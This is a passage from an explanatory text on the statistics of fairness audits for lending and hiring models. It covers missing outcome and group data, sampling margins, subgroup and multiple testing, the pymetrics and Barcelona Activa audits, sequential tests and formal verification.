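Base rates, true-positive rates and false-positive rates all depend on the missing cells.

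An audit that uses only the borrowers can't detect a difference in true-positive rates. All 480 known repayers in group 1 got a loan, and so did all 320 in group 2, so the rate would be 100% in both groups. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the gap between groups measured this way is always zero, so any lender would pass.

The auditor could instead report the full range of possible values. If none of the refused applicants in group 1 would have repaid, the group's true-positive rate is 100%. If all of them would have repaid, it is 480 out of 920, or 52%. The range for group 2 is 36% to 100%. The gap could therefore be anything from 48 percentage points in favour of group 2 to 64 points in favour of group 1, which is too wide to be useful.

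The same problem limits tests of a new model. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a company that wanted to improve its small loans. The company had repayment records for applicants whom the loan officers approved and the model would have rejected, but not for those whom the officers refused and the model would have approved, because they never received loans.

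### Estimating the missing outcomes

Lenders often estimate how refused applicants would have behaved from the records of similar borrowers, a practice called reject inference. They usually assume that refused applicants would have repaid as often as borrowers with the same recorded characteristics. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that an assumption of this kind lets an auditor determine exactly the best available trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. Without it, the auditor can only narrow down what those trade-offs might be.

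The assumption fails if loan officers act on something they don't record, such as an applicant's manner in an interview. If they lend to the most convincing people with weak records, those borrowers will probably repay more often than the people they refused would have.

The invented lender has a more basic problem. It never lends to anyone with a weak record, so it has no repayment data on these applicants. Suppose its auditor learns from another source that 20% of all applicants with weak records would repay, and applies that figure to both groups. The auditor would estimate that the lender refused 88 good borrowers in group 1 and 112 in group 2, but the real numbers are 120 and 80. The estimated true-positive rates would be 84.5% and 74.1%, so the auditor would report a 10-point gap even though the real rates are equal.

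Valdrighi and colleagues give a formula for a similar error. If *r* is the share of a group that the lender refuses, and *ε* is the average error in estimating whether those people would repay, then

estimated gap in base rates = true gap + (*r*₁*ε*₁ − *r*₂*ε*₂).

Estimates that are right on average can still distort a comparison between groups. Here the estimate is 7.3 percentage points too low for refused applicants in group 1 and 5.7 points too high for those in group 2, which shrinks the gap in base rates from 20 points to 13.6.

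Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, tested the effect using 7,414 loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank had funded only 44.9% of them, and nobody knew whether the other applicants would have defaulted, so the researchers simulated funding decisions and defaults for everyone. This meant they knew the true disparity between richer and poorer regions. Every method they tried understated it when they looked only at funded applicants. Their simulation satisfied the assumption behind reject inference, so it doesn't test what happens when loan officers use unrecorded information. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, varied that assumption with data from a large Australian financial institution and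 found that doing so meaningfully changed how credit scores compared across groups.

Past decisions can also undermine attempts to make a model fairer. If a lender was stricter with one group, the people it approved from that group tend to be unusually safe borrowers. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, show that a developer who equalises true-positive rates among past borrowers can set that group's approval threshold too high for ordinary applicants. In their simulated lending example, the disadvantaged group's threshold was always too high.

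The most reliable remedy is to approve a few people at random. If the invented lender approved a random 5% of weak records, it would expect to lend to 22 people in group 1, of whom 6 would repay, and 28 in group 2, of whom 4 would repay. Multiplying the repayments by 20 gives the correct totals, 120 and 80. But samples this small would leave a wide margin of error, and about 40 of the 50 loans would default.

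### Guessing people's groups

Auditors often don't know which group each person belongs to. Organisations may never have asked, and some people decline to answer. US rules generally bar lenders from asking about race, except for certain loans such as mortgages.

A common workaround is to estimate race from surname and address using census data. If surname and area are unrelated within each group, Bayes' rule gives

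P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group).

Suppose 70% of people with a certain surname belong to group 2. An applicant with that surname lives in the south of the city, where 90% of group 2 and 10% of group 1 live. The odds that the applicant belongs to group 2 are (0.7 × 0.9) to (0.3 × 0.1), or 21 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

The auditor can then assign each person to the more likely group, or count them partly in each, so that someone with a 90% chance of belonging to group 1 counts as 0.9 of a person in group 1 and 0.1 in group 2. Both methods can give the wrong gap. In the table, the auditor knows only whether each of the lender's 2,000 applicants lives in the north or south, and the true gap in approvals is always 12 points.

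| Approvals within each area | Gap using the likelier group | Gap using partial counts |
|---|---|---|
| Each group has the same approval rate in both areas | 9.6 | 7.7 |
| Both groups have the same approval rate within each area | 15.0 | 12.0 |
| 80% of group 2 in the north and 30% of group 1 in the south get loans | 22.0 | 17.6 |

In the first row, assigning people to the likelier group gives an impact ratio of 0.82, so the lender appears to pass the four-fifths rule even though its true ratio is 0.786. In the last row, the people whom the auditor assigns to the wrong group have results that are unusual for their own group, which makes the gap look much larger than it is.

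Chen, Kallus and colleagues explained these errors in *Fairness Under Unawareness* in 2019. Partial counting gets a group's approval rate wrong by

−E[ Cov(*D*, *G* | *Z*) ] / P(*G* = 1),

where *D* is 1 for approval, *G* is 1 for members of the group, and *Z* is the information used to guess the group. The error is zero if group and approval are unrelated among people with the same surname and address. An auditor can hardly take that for granted, because it would rule out a lender that treats neighbours differently because of race. On mortgage data, the researchers found that assigning people to the likelier group generally overstated disparities, while partial counting tended to understate them.

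In 2020, Kallus, Mao and Zhou showed how to calculate every gap consistent with the available data, instead of a single estimate. In the table's first row, 548 of the 1,000 applicants in the north get loans, and 900 of the 1,000 belong to group 1. Between 448 and 548 of the approved applicants there must therefore belong to group 1. In the south, the number is between 0 and 100. Group 1's overall approval rate is therefore between 44.8% and 64.8%, and the gap could be anything from 10.4 points in favour of group 2 to 29.6 points in favour of group 1.

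That range doesn't establish which group does better. If location identified people's groups correctly 99% of the time, the range would be only four points wide. An auditor who can't get better information should publish the range, since a single estimate would hide how much the result depends on untested assumptions.

### Tomar's test of incomplete group data

Missing group data can also affect which model an auditor recommends. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) simulated audits using US census survey data on income, employment, health coverage and moving home. Each audit compared a standard model with four versions meant to be fairer, and chose one by a fixed rule. Tomar then hid some or all of the race and sex labels, at random or mostly from people outside the largest group, and checked whether the choice changed.

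Hiding labels changed the audit's recommendation in 37.3% of 22,400 comparisons. To find out how much of this was ordinary noise, Tomar reran the audits with complete labels and a different random seed, the number that controls a program's random choices. The recommendation changed in 53.8% of those comparisons, so on this evidence, hiding labels disrupts an audit less than rerunning it with a new seed.

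But the comparison is not quite fair, because hiding labels left the sample of people unchanged, while a new seed also drew a different sample. Tomar acknowledges that reruns on a fixed sample would vary less, so some of the missing-data results might then exceed the baseline. The 53.8% figure is also worrying, because an auditor's recommendation can depend heavily on chance even with complete data.

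With no group labels, the recommendation changed 60.2% of the time. This figure overstates the effect of missing labels, because two of the methods need group labels to do anything and produced the same model as standard training without them. Counting identical models as one reduced the figure to 43.7%.

The study also doesn't show that auditors can measure gaps accurately without knowing people's groups. Tomar hid the group labels only while building the models and restored them to measure fairness, but an auditor who lacks the labels has to do both without them.

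Tomar proposes that every audit report disclose nine things:

| Question | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| What did the audit compare? | All the candidate methods, the rule for choosing among them, and any that make identical predictions |
| How does the result compare with noise? | How often reruns with complete data change the result, how many people's groups are known, and whether some groups have more missing data |
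| Who bears the cost? | Gaps for combinations such as race and sex, accuracy for the worst-served group, and how often a different group becomes the worst-served |

New York City already requires employers to make some of these disclosures, including the number of people whose group is unknown. The accuracy figures can also reveal levelling down, which Tomar found when one method equalised error rates and lowered overall accuracy by 13.3 percentage points. But none of the nine disclosures concerns the target label, so the company behind the health-care algorithm could have made all of them without mentioning that the algorithm predicted cost instead of illness.

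## From a sample to a claim about groups

Even an auditor who has accurate outcome data and knows everyone's group usually sees only some of the people a model scores. Their results will differ by chance from everyone else's. The auditor has to work out how much of a measured gap between groups could be due to chance, or whether chance could explain the absence of one.

### How wide the margin is

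Suppose the invented lender's auditor draws 200 applicants at random from each group and finds that the lender approved 56% of those from group 1 and 44% of those from group 2. The gap is 12 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap typically varies from one sample to the next, is

√[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ ],

where *p* is a group's approval rate and *n* is the number of people sampled from it. Here that is 4.96 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 9.7 points, either way, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3 to 21.7 points.

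The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many applicants. The auditor would need about 4,730 applicants per group to get the margin down to 2 points either way.

Error rates need even larger samples, because each rate is calculated from only some of the people sampled. Of the 200 applicants from each group, about 120 in group 1 and 80 in group 2 would repay. If the lender approves 80% of these repayers in each group, the margin of error on the gap in true-positive rates is 11.3 points.

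These margins account only for chance differences between samples. If a debt collector has wrongly listed good borrowers as defaulters, an auditor with a million records will get a very narrow interval around the wrong number.

### When a test finds no significant gap

Suppose the auditor samples only 50 people per group, and the lender approved 28 from group 1 and 22 from group 2. The gap is still 12 points, but the 95% interval runs from −7.5 to 31.5. Because the interval includes zero, the difference is not statistically significant by a standard test. With samples this small, the test would miss the lender's real gap more than three times in four. A company that wants to pass the audit therefore has a reason to keep the sample small.

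An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the other side. The auditor chooses a tolerance, such as 5 points, and presumes that the gap is at least that large until the data show otherwise. The model passes only if the whole interval for the gap lies between −5 and +5. (Statisticians usually use a 90% interval for this, which limits the chance of a wrong pass to 5%.)

| Approved, group 1 / group 2 | 95% interval for the gap | Standard test | Equivalence test |
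|---|---|---|---|
| 28 of 50 / 22 of 50 | −7.5 to 31.5 | No significant gap | Fail |
| 100 of 200 / 100 of 200 | −9.8 to 9.8 | No significant gap | Fail |
| 112 of 200 / 88 of 200 | 2.3 to 21.7 | Significant gap | Fail |
| 5,100 of 10,000 / 4,900 of 10,000 | 0.6 to 3.4 | Significant gap | Pass |

In the second row, the lender approved the same number of people from each group, but the sample is too small to rule out a gap of more than 5 points. With approval rates near 50%, a sample must include at least 542 people per group to have any chance of passing. A lender with no real gap would need about 1,710 per group to have an 80% chance of passing. In the last row, the gap is almost certainly real but smaller than the tolerance.

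Some published audits meet this higher standard. Vohra and Ravikiran's interval for the gap in hiring callbacks, −0.5 to +0.2 percentage points, would pass with a tolerance of one point. But statistics can't determine which tolerance an auditor should choose. In a group of a million applicants, a gap of 5 points amounts to 50,000 decisions.

### Combinations of race and sex

A model can pass an audit by race and an audit by sex and still treat people of one race and sex very badly. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which half the population is black, half is white, and each half has as many men as women. A model that approves only black men and white women approves 50% of each race and 50% of each sex, but no black women or white men. The researchers also found less extreme cases when they trained models on real data by standard methods.

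Four combinations are easy to check. But 18 yes-or-no attributes have 262,144 combinations, and an auditor might also consider subgroups based on a weighted sum of attributes, of which there are infinitely many. Nor can the auditor demand equal treatment for every conceivable subgroup, because any imperfect model is unfair to the set of people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the audit to subgroups that fit a fixed type of simple rule. For each one, they require

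(subgroup's share of the population) × |subgroup's approval rate − overall approval rate| ≤ *γ*,

where *γ* is the tolerance. For black women in the example, the left side is 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125.

Multiplying by the subgroup's share keeps tiny subgroups, whose rates are very uncertain, from dominating the audit, but it also gives them less protection. A lender that approved half of all applicants but nobody from a subgroup that made up 1% of the population would score only 0.005. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) proposes confidence intervals instead, which would at least show how little the auditor knows about such a subgroup.

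The main obstacle is computing time rather than data. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a mistreated subgroup is essentially the same problem as using protected attributes alone to predict the model's decisions slightly better than by guessing. In the example, the rule "black man or white woman" predicts every decision and identifies the people the model favours. Computer scientists already knew that such prediction problems can be extremely hard. Under standard assumptions, therefore, there are some populations for which no efficient algorithm can audit all combinations of attributes or all weighted sums. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) shows that weighted sums remain hard even when the attributes follow a bell curve, though it gives a method with guarantees for a narrower class of subgroups.

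These are worst cases, and ordinary methods such as regression often work well on real data. Kearns and colleagues used regression to search for mistreated subgroups in a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes. An auditor can use new data to confirm a subgroup found this way, but finding none doesn't prove that none exists.

### Testing many groups at once

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If an auditor tests 50 groups at the 5% level and the model treats them all alike, an average of 2.5 groups will still show a significant gap.

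*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives separate methods for flagging groups that a model may be harming and for certifying groups that it treats acceptably. Its standard for certification is stricter because a false certificate does more damage than a false flag.

When flagging groups, the auditor uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. The auditor calculates a p-value for each group, which measures how surprising the group's result would be if its gap were within the tolerance, and ranks the groups from smallest p-value to largest. With 50 groups and a limit of 10%, the auditor finds the last group whose p-value is at most 0.002 times its rank, then flags that group and every group ranked before it.

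A certificate requires every bound to hold at once. The software redraws the audit data at random many times, each time recording the largest error in any group's estimate after adjusting for group size. The 95th percentile of these errors gives a margin wide enough for all the groups together. This standard is hard to meet with little data. In one simulation of a related certification method, an auditor with 100 cases could certify only 14.5% of the groups that deserved it, compared with 70.9% for an auditor with 1,600 cases.

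Cherian and Candès applied both methods to the COMPAS risk scores of 6,781 Florida defendants. They looked for combinations of race, sex and age in which the false-positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average, and flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. Among Black defendants, too, high false-positive rates were concentrated among the young, which ProPublica's comparison by race alone could not show. The "higher risk" label was at least as accurate for Black defendants as for white ones, but it was less accurate than average for women, especially women under 25.

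### The pymetrics audits

An auditor also has to choose which decisions to count together. That choice determined what auditors found at pymetrics, which sold hiring software based on games.

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in its database. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. Pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model it built.

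In 2021, Christo Wilson and colleagues published an audit that pymetrics funded and some of its staff co-wrote. They inspected seven models and confirmed that pymetrics had constrained the models during training to avoid adverse impact.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed the outcomes of 4.2 million real applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under their agreement with pymetrics, the company could remove confidential information from the paper but could not veto its findings. The researchers counted a position as having adverse impact if the impact ratio was below four-fifths and the difference was statistically significant.

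| Analysis | Result for Black applicants |
|---|---|
| All positions pooled | 52.5% recommended, against 58.3% of White applicants (ratio 0.90) |
| Each position tested separately | Adverse impact in 136 of 772 positions (17.6%) |
| Each position, corrected for multiple tests | Adverse impact in 82 of 772 positions (10.6%) |
| Applications to those 82 positions | 39,986, or 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants |

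The last figure uses the count after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction with a 5% limit, so only about four of the 82 positions should be false alarms. After correction, 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact against Asian applicants, and those positions received 14.7% of Asian applicants' applications.

Pooling hides such positions because it mixes them with many others where the gap is small or runs the other way. Bommasani and colleagues point out that software that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could have equal pooled rates for men and women. Under US guidelines, each job is assessed separately, so testing by position fits them better. An employer is responsible for its own jobs, and an applicant doesn't benefit from a fairer model at another company.

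The flagged tenth of positions received a quarter of the applications because they were larger, averaging 488 applications from Black applicants, compared with at most 166 for the other positions tested. Gaps are also easier to detect in larger samples, so some of the small positions that passed may have had gaps just as wide.

The two audits are compatible. The 2021 audit examined how pymetrics trained its models, and a model that meets a constraint in training can still produce a gap among later applicants. Seven positions is also a very small sample. If 10.6% of positions have adverse impact, an auditor who picked seven at random would have a 46% chance of finding no adverse impact.

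Only 40% of applicants in the data reported their race. Bommasani and colleagues think this makes their totals too low, since they had to leave out positions where too few applicants had reported it. The rates could be wrong in either direction if people who report their race differ from those who don't. Many applicants lived outside the United States, where the four-fifths rule doesn't apply. The researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job and didn't know whom employers finally hired, so they can't say whether any employer broke the law. The data end in 2022, the year another company bought pymetrics, so they can't show how its software behaves now.

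When the researchers combined race and sex, 43.8% of applications from Black women and 35.4% of those from Black men went to positions with adverse impact on their group, compared with 25.9% for Black applicants as a whole. Part of the increase may come from the method, which compares each group with whichever group did best in that position. With more and smaller groups, the best rate is more likely to be high by chance.

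They also found a harm that comparisons between groups would miss. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If each application had an independent 41.8% chance of rejection, the average in these data, the share would be about 3%. Applicants' game results carried over from one employer to the next for 330 days, and 42 models were used for positions at more than one company.

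### Barcelona's employment agency

Another audit from 2026 found the same contrast between overall and more detailed results. Barcelona Activa, a city agency, matches jobseekers with employers. Its analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, and send shortlists to employers. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) analysed about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from September 2017 to September 2022. Galdón-Clavell wrote the audit for Eticas, an auditing firm, and recommends continuous monitoring supported by independent evaluators, a service such firms could sell.

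Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, and the difference was not statistically significant. But women did worse than men in some parts of the process:

| Candidates | Women's shortlisting rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Jobs paying under €15,000 | 1.01 |
| Jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000 | 0.79 |
| Jobs paying over €24,000 | 0.83 |
| Full-time jobs | 0.76 |
| Candidates aged 16 to 25 | 0.94 |
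| Candidates aged 46 to 55 | 0.77 |

The records also contained nobody aged 55 or over, although this age group made up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The agency may have failed to reach older people, or somebody may have removed their records.

Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of overall results would have called the system fair. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The hiring figures imply that women were hired at about 93% of the rate for men, and although the difference was not statistically significant, that doesn't establish that the rates were equal. The agency also doesn't systematically record what employers do with its shortlists. The comparison mixes two stages as well, since the overall figures are for hiring and the disparities are in shortlisting. Analysts shortlisted women less often overall, so an auditor who checked that stage would have seen a gap without dividing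 the data by salary or age.

The reported results may look more significant than they are, because one candidate can appear in many pairings and the tests treat each pairing as independent. A quarter of the records lacked the candidate's sex, and none showed qualifications or experience. TalentClue let analysts filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did. The audit therefore can't separate the effects of the candidates' backgrounds, TalentClue's search and the analysts' choices.

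Some results are convincing even with few cases. Analysts shortlisted about ten of the 285 entries for non-binary candidates, or 3.5%. The 95% interval is roughly 2% to 6%, well below the 11.9% rate for men.

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate halved over the same period, from about 18% to 9%, which would have halved the gap even if women's chances relative to men's had stayed the same. But women's relative chances also improved. If the two groups were about equal in size, the ratio of women's rate to men's rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87. An auditor using the four-fifths benchmark would have failed the agency in 2017 and passed it in 2022, although Galdón-Clavell found no record of anyone retraining a model or trying to close the gap.

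### Why findings go out of date

Even if the model doesn't change, an advertising campaign in group 2 could raise the invented lender's impact ratio, and a recession could lower it. Suppose a recession cuts the share of applicants who would repay from 60% to 55% in group 1 and from 40% to 30% in group 2. If credit records predict repayment as well as before, the lender approves 53% of group 1 and 38% of group 2, and its impact ratio falls from 0.786 to 0.72.

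A change in the model is easier to check, because the auditor can run the old and new versions on the same stored applications. If the new version changes no more than 1% of the decisions in each group, neither approval rate can move by more than 1 percentage point, so the gap can't move by more than 2 points. This limit holds only for applicants like the stored ones. A new version that changes many decisions needs a new audit.

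Such audits can take months, and companies often want to update their models sooner. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, propose that the company tell the auditor which models it might switch to. The auditor then works out which of them would keep the gap in selection rates about the same. Yan and Zhang had earlier proposed requiring the new model to give the same answers on a set of audited cases, but this let the company change almost nothing. Ajarra and Basu prove that their approach works for any finite list of candidate models, given enough data, but not for every family of models flexible enough to fit any data.

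A model that keeps the audited gap may still become worse in other ways. The invented lender could ignore credit records and approve a random 56% of group 1 and 44% of group 2. The gap and the impact ratio would stay the same, but the true-positive rate would fall from 80% in both groups to 56% and 44%. An update that preserves one finding can invalidate the rest of the audit, even if nobody intends to mislead the auditor.

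### Testing as decisions come in

Auditors can test a model continually instead of every few years, but frequent testing raises the chance of a false alarm. An auditor who tests a perfectly fair model on a new sample every month, at the 5% level, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. The chance also rises if the auditor keeps adding people to a single sample, retests each time, and stops as soon as the result becomes significant.

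Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solve this by treating the audit as a series of bets. Imagine a sceptic who starts with $1. Before each pair of decisions, one from each group, she bets a fifth of her money that the lender favours group 1. If only the applicant from group 1 gets a loan, her money grows by 20%. If only the applicant from group 2 does, it shrinks by 20%. Otherwise it stays the same. After *t* pairs, she has

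*K*ₜ = *K*ₜ₋₁ × [1 + *λ*ₜ(*Ŷ*₁ − *Ŷ*₂)],

where *Ŷ* is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and *λ*ₜ is the share she bets, here 0.2.

If the groups have equal approval rates, she can't expect to gain. A theorem called Ville's inequality implies that her chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. An auditor can therefore check after every pair and report a gap once the total reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole audit. For the invented lender, reaching $20 would take about 220 pairs on average. The actual method uses earlier results to adjust the size and direction of the bet.

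The researchers compared the betting method with repeated standard tests on credit, census and insurance data. Without a correction for repetition, the standard tests were occasionally faster than betting, but only when they gave false alarms more than half the time. With a correction, they were usually slower. Betting also kept its error rate when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps, but it may miss a gap that appears briefly and then closes.

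An auditor can also bet that the gap exceeds a tolerance. The time needed is then roughly proportional to 1/(Δ − *ε*)², where Δ is the true gap and *ε* is the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 points, a gap of 6 points would take about 49 times as long to detect as the lender's gap of 12 points.

A betting test can report a gap but never that a model is fair. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, use a method that can reach either verdict. After each query, it finds the best explanation of the data with a gap above the tolerance and the best with a gap below it, then compares how well they fit. The auditor stops when one fits much better or the budget runs out. They tested income models trained on the Adult data and on similar census records from California, with a tolerance of 5 points between men and women and a budget of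 up to 4,000 queries. The table shows results for one type of model over 20 runs.

| Data and measure | True gap, points | Average queries | Correct verdict | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, selection rates | 17.2 | 191 | 100% | 0% |
| California census, selection rates | 9.2 | 2,349 | 75% | 25% |
| California census, true-positive rates | 2.0 | 2,711 | 70% | 30% |
| Adult, true-positive rates | 7.5 | 2,751 | 20% | 80% |

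Access to the model's raw scores cut the number of queries in the second row to 708, but that test measured a gap in scores rather than in decisions. Access to the scores didn't help in the last row, where most runs remained undecided.

The method's stopping points don't guarantee a particular error rate. For another model, whose gap in true-positive rates was only 0.9 points, two of the 20 runs wrongly reported a violation. More often, the method reached no verdict on models close to the tolerance. A regulator that requires a verdict in every case would have to decide in advance whether an audit without a verdict counts as a pass.

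## What can be guaranteed about a model

A regulator may want something firmer than an estimate that chance can change or that expires with the next update. A guarantee has the form

*model M has property P on population D, with error at most e.*

For the invented lender, *M* could be version 3 of its model, *P* a 12-point gap in approval rates, and *D* the 2,000 people who applied in 2025. If the auditor has the decision on every applicant, *e* is zero. If the auditor has only a random sample of 200 people from each group, *e* is 9.7 points at 95% confidence.

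Explaining how a model reaches its decisions does not limit the gap in approval rates between groups. The lender approves fewer people in group 2 because fewer of them have strong records, but that explanation would be equally true of a gap of 2 percentage points or 50. Feature attributions do not limit the gap either, because they can assign zero importance to a protected attribute in a model with the largest possible gap. An auditor can prove a limit by counting decisions, without understanding the model.

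### Proving a property from the model itself

An auditor with full access can use formal verification, which treats the model as a mathematical formula and proves facts about its output for every possible input. To check whether an applicant's group can ever change the decision, the auditor uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions. The solver looks for an *x*, *a* and *a′* such that

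*f*(*x*, *a*) ≠ *f*(*x*, *a′*).

A formal verifier can search for two applications that differ only in the applicant's group but receive different decisions from the model. Finding such a pair shows that group influences the decision. A proof that no such pair exists covers every possible application, including ones that test queries would miss.

The main obstacle is the size of the model. In the most common kind of neural network, each hidden unit outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs. Once the solver fixes which units output zero, the network becomes a linear formula. But 10 hidden units allow up to 1,024 combinations, and 100 allow up to about 10³⁰. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of units.

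Proving a limit on the gap between groups also requires an assumption about who applies. The lender's gap is the share of group 1 with strong records minus the same share for group 2. If the auditor assumes shares of 56% and 44%, the proof gives a gap of 12 points, but only while the mix of applicants stays the same. The auditor could instead assume only that the shares differ by at most 15 points, and prove that the gap is at most 15 points. That proof covers many populations, but the auditor still needs data to show that the real one is among them.

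Neither property implies the other. The postcode lender has the first property but still has an 80-point gap. The lender that applies opposite rules to the two groups has no gap but lacks the first property.

Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, built a system that issues a certificate to one applicant at a time. The certificate is a distance *ε* such that, for an applicant *x*\* and every possible applicant *x*,

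‖*x* − *x*\*‖ ≤ *ε* implies *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*\*),

where the distance ignores protected attributes. Anyone whose other inputs are that close to the applicant's gets the same decision, whatever their race or sex.

To find *ε*, the system sets the protected attributes to each possible combination in turn. For each combination, it searches outwards from the applicant until it reaches a point where the decision changes. The certificate reports the shortest distance from the applicant to any of these points. To save computing time, the system uses an approximation that can make *ε* too small but never too large.

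On a German credit dataset, each certificate took an average of 1.17 minutes to produce on one Intel i9 processor, including a cryptographic proof that the system computed the certificate correctly. The networks in the *FairProof* experiments were tiny, with at most 130 parameters (the numbers that a network learns in training), according to *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024). One network had two hidden layers, with 8 and 2 units.

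A short distance doesn't necessarily indicate unfairness, because any model will give one to an applicant just above its cutoff. A model can also have a large gap despite long distances. If the postcode lender measured location in kilometres, for example, an applicant living 5 km north of the dividing line would get a reassuring certificate of 5 km.

Proofs about much larger models are possible if the auditor accepts a looser result. *FairZK* (2025) calculates an upper limit on unfairness from a model's parameters and some aggregate information about its inputs, without running the model on any dataset. It produced a proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. The limit is only as reliable as the aggregate information, and the model's actual unfairness may be well below it.

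### Choosing queries well

An auditor with black-box access can't examine the model's formula, but can choose each query based on earlier answers. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) studies how much this helps. In the paper, the auditor knows the population and the family of models that the provider's model belongs to, but not which member of the family it is.

Suppose a lender approves everyone above a secret cutoff on a credit score, and there are 1,024 possible cutoffs. The auditor asks about an applicant in the middle of the range, and the answer eliminates half the cutoffs. Repeating this on the remaining range identifies the cutoff in ten queries. Since the auditor knows how many people in each group have each score, they can calculate the gap in approval rates between groups exactly. They would need about 4,730 applicants per group to estimate it within 2 percentage points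 by random sampling.

The auditor could often stop even sooner, because the aim is to find the gap and not the model. Let *V* be the set of models that fit the answers so far. The number of further queries the auditor needs in the worst case is

Cost(*V*) = 0 if the gaps of all models in *V* lie within 2*e* of one another,

Cost(*V*) = 1 + min over *x* of max over *y* of Cost(*V*[*x*, *y*]) otherwise,

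where *V*[*x*, *y*] contains the models in *V* that answer *y* to query *x*. The auditor picks the query whose least helpful answer leaves the least work, and finally reports the midpoint of the remaining gaps. That midpoint is within *e* of the true gap.

Yan and Zhang prove that no deterministic strategy can guarantee this accuracy with fewer queries, but computing the best query is intractable in general. They also give a more practical randomised method. It needs somewhat more queries and involves training many models, which is slow when the models are large.

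The reduction in queries is greatest for simple models. For certain linear models with *d* inputs, and populations that meet certain mathematical conditions, the number of queries grows roughly as *d* × log(1/*e*), compared with 1/*e*² for random sampling. Halving the error *e* therefore adds a fixed number of queries instead of quadrupling the total. More flexible model families require more queries. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves that, when an auditor compares several groups at once, the number of queries must grow with a measure of the family's flexibility, even if the provider is honest.

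This approach also guarantees more than an accurate estimate of the current model's gap. When the auditor stops, every model in the family that fits the answers has nearly the same gap, so the finding still holds if the provider later switches to another of those models.

### When the model could give any answer

Suppose instead that the family contains every possible rule. The decision on one applicant then reveals nothing about the decision on anyone else. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that no strategy for choosing queries can then give a stronger guarantee than random sampling. Among all the models that fit the audited answers, the distance between the smallest and largest possible gap is

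2 − (share of group 1 audited + share of group 2 audited).

If the auditor queries 200 of the lender's 1,000 applicants in each group, the possible values of the gap between the groups still span 160 percentage points, whichever 200 the auditor picks. The full range is 200 points, from a 100-point gap in favour of one group to a 100-point gap in favour of the other.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much wider the existing gap could become. They assume that the audited answers bind the provider, so the model in use must match them, but that it may give any answer to anyone else. Let *N* be the number of decisions whose reversal would widen the gap. These are the refusals in the group with the higher approval rate and the approvals in the other group. If the auditor checks *B* applicants and the larger group has *s*_max members, the largest possible increase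 in the gap is at least

(*N* − *B*) / *s*_max,

or zero if *B* exceeds *N*. When the groups are the same size and the auditor chooses as well as possible, the increase is exactly this.

The invented lender refuses 440 people in group 1 and approves 440 in group 2, so *N* is 880. If the lender is bound by its answers on only 400 chosen applicants, the gap across all 2,000 applicants could rise by (880 − 400)/1,000, or 48 points, from 12 points to 60. To rule out any increase, the auditor would need binding answers on all 880.

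At best, the auditor can limit the gap to 60 points, and only by drawing all 400 applicants from those 880. A representative sample of 400 would include only about 176 of them, so the gap could reach 82 points. But the auditor needs a representative sample to estimate the current gap. Verma and colleagues prove a second bound that reflects this conflict between measuring a gap and limiting how much it can change.

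These numbers are consistent with the theorem about random sampling, which concerns the whole range of possible gaps. With 200 carefully chosen people from each group, the range runs from 100 points in favour of group 2 to 60 points in favour of group 1. With a representative sample, it runs from 78 points in favour of group 2 to 82 points in favour of group 1. Both ranges are 160 points wide.

### Why real models may be more constrained

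The bound depends on the assumption that a model can treat any two applicants differently. The invented lender's model can't, because its only input is whether a record is strong or weak. If the auditor can confirm that, two queries determine all 2,000 decisions, and the gap can't change for these applicants.

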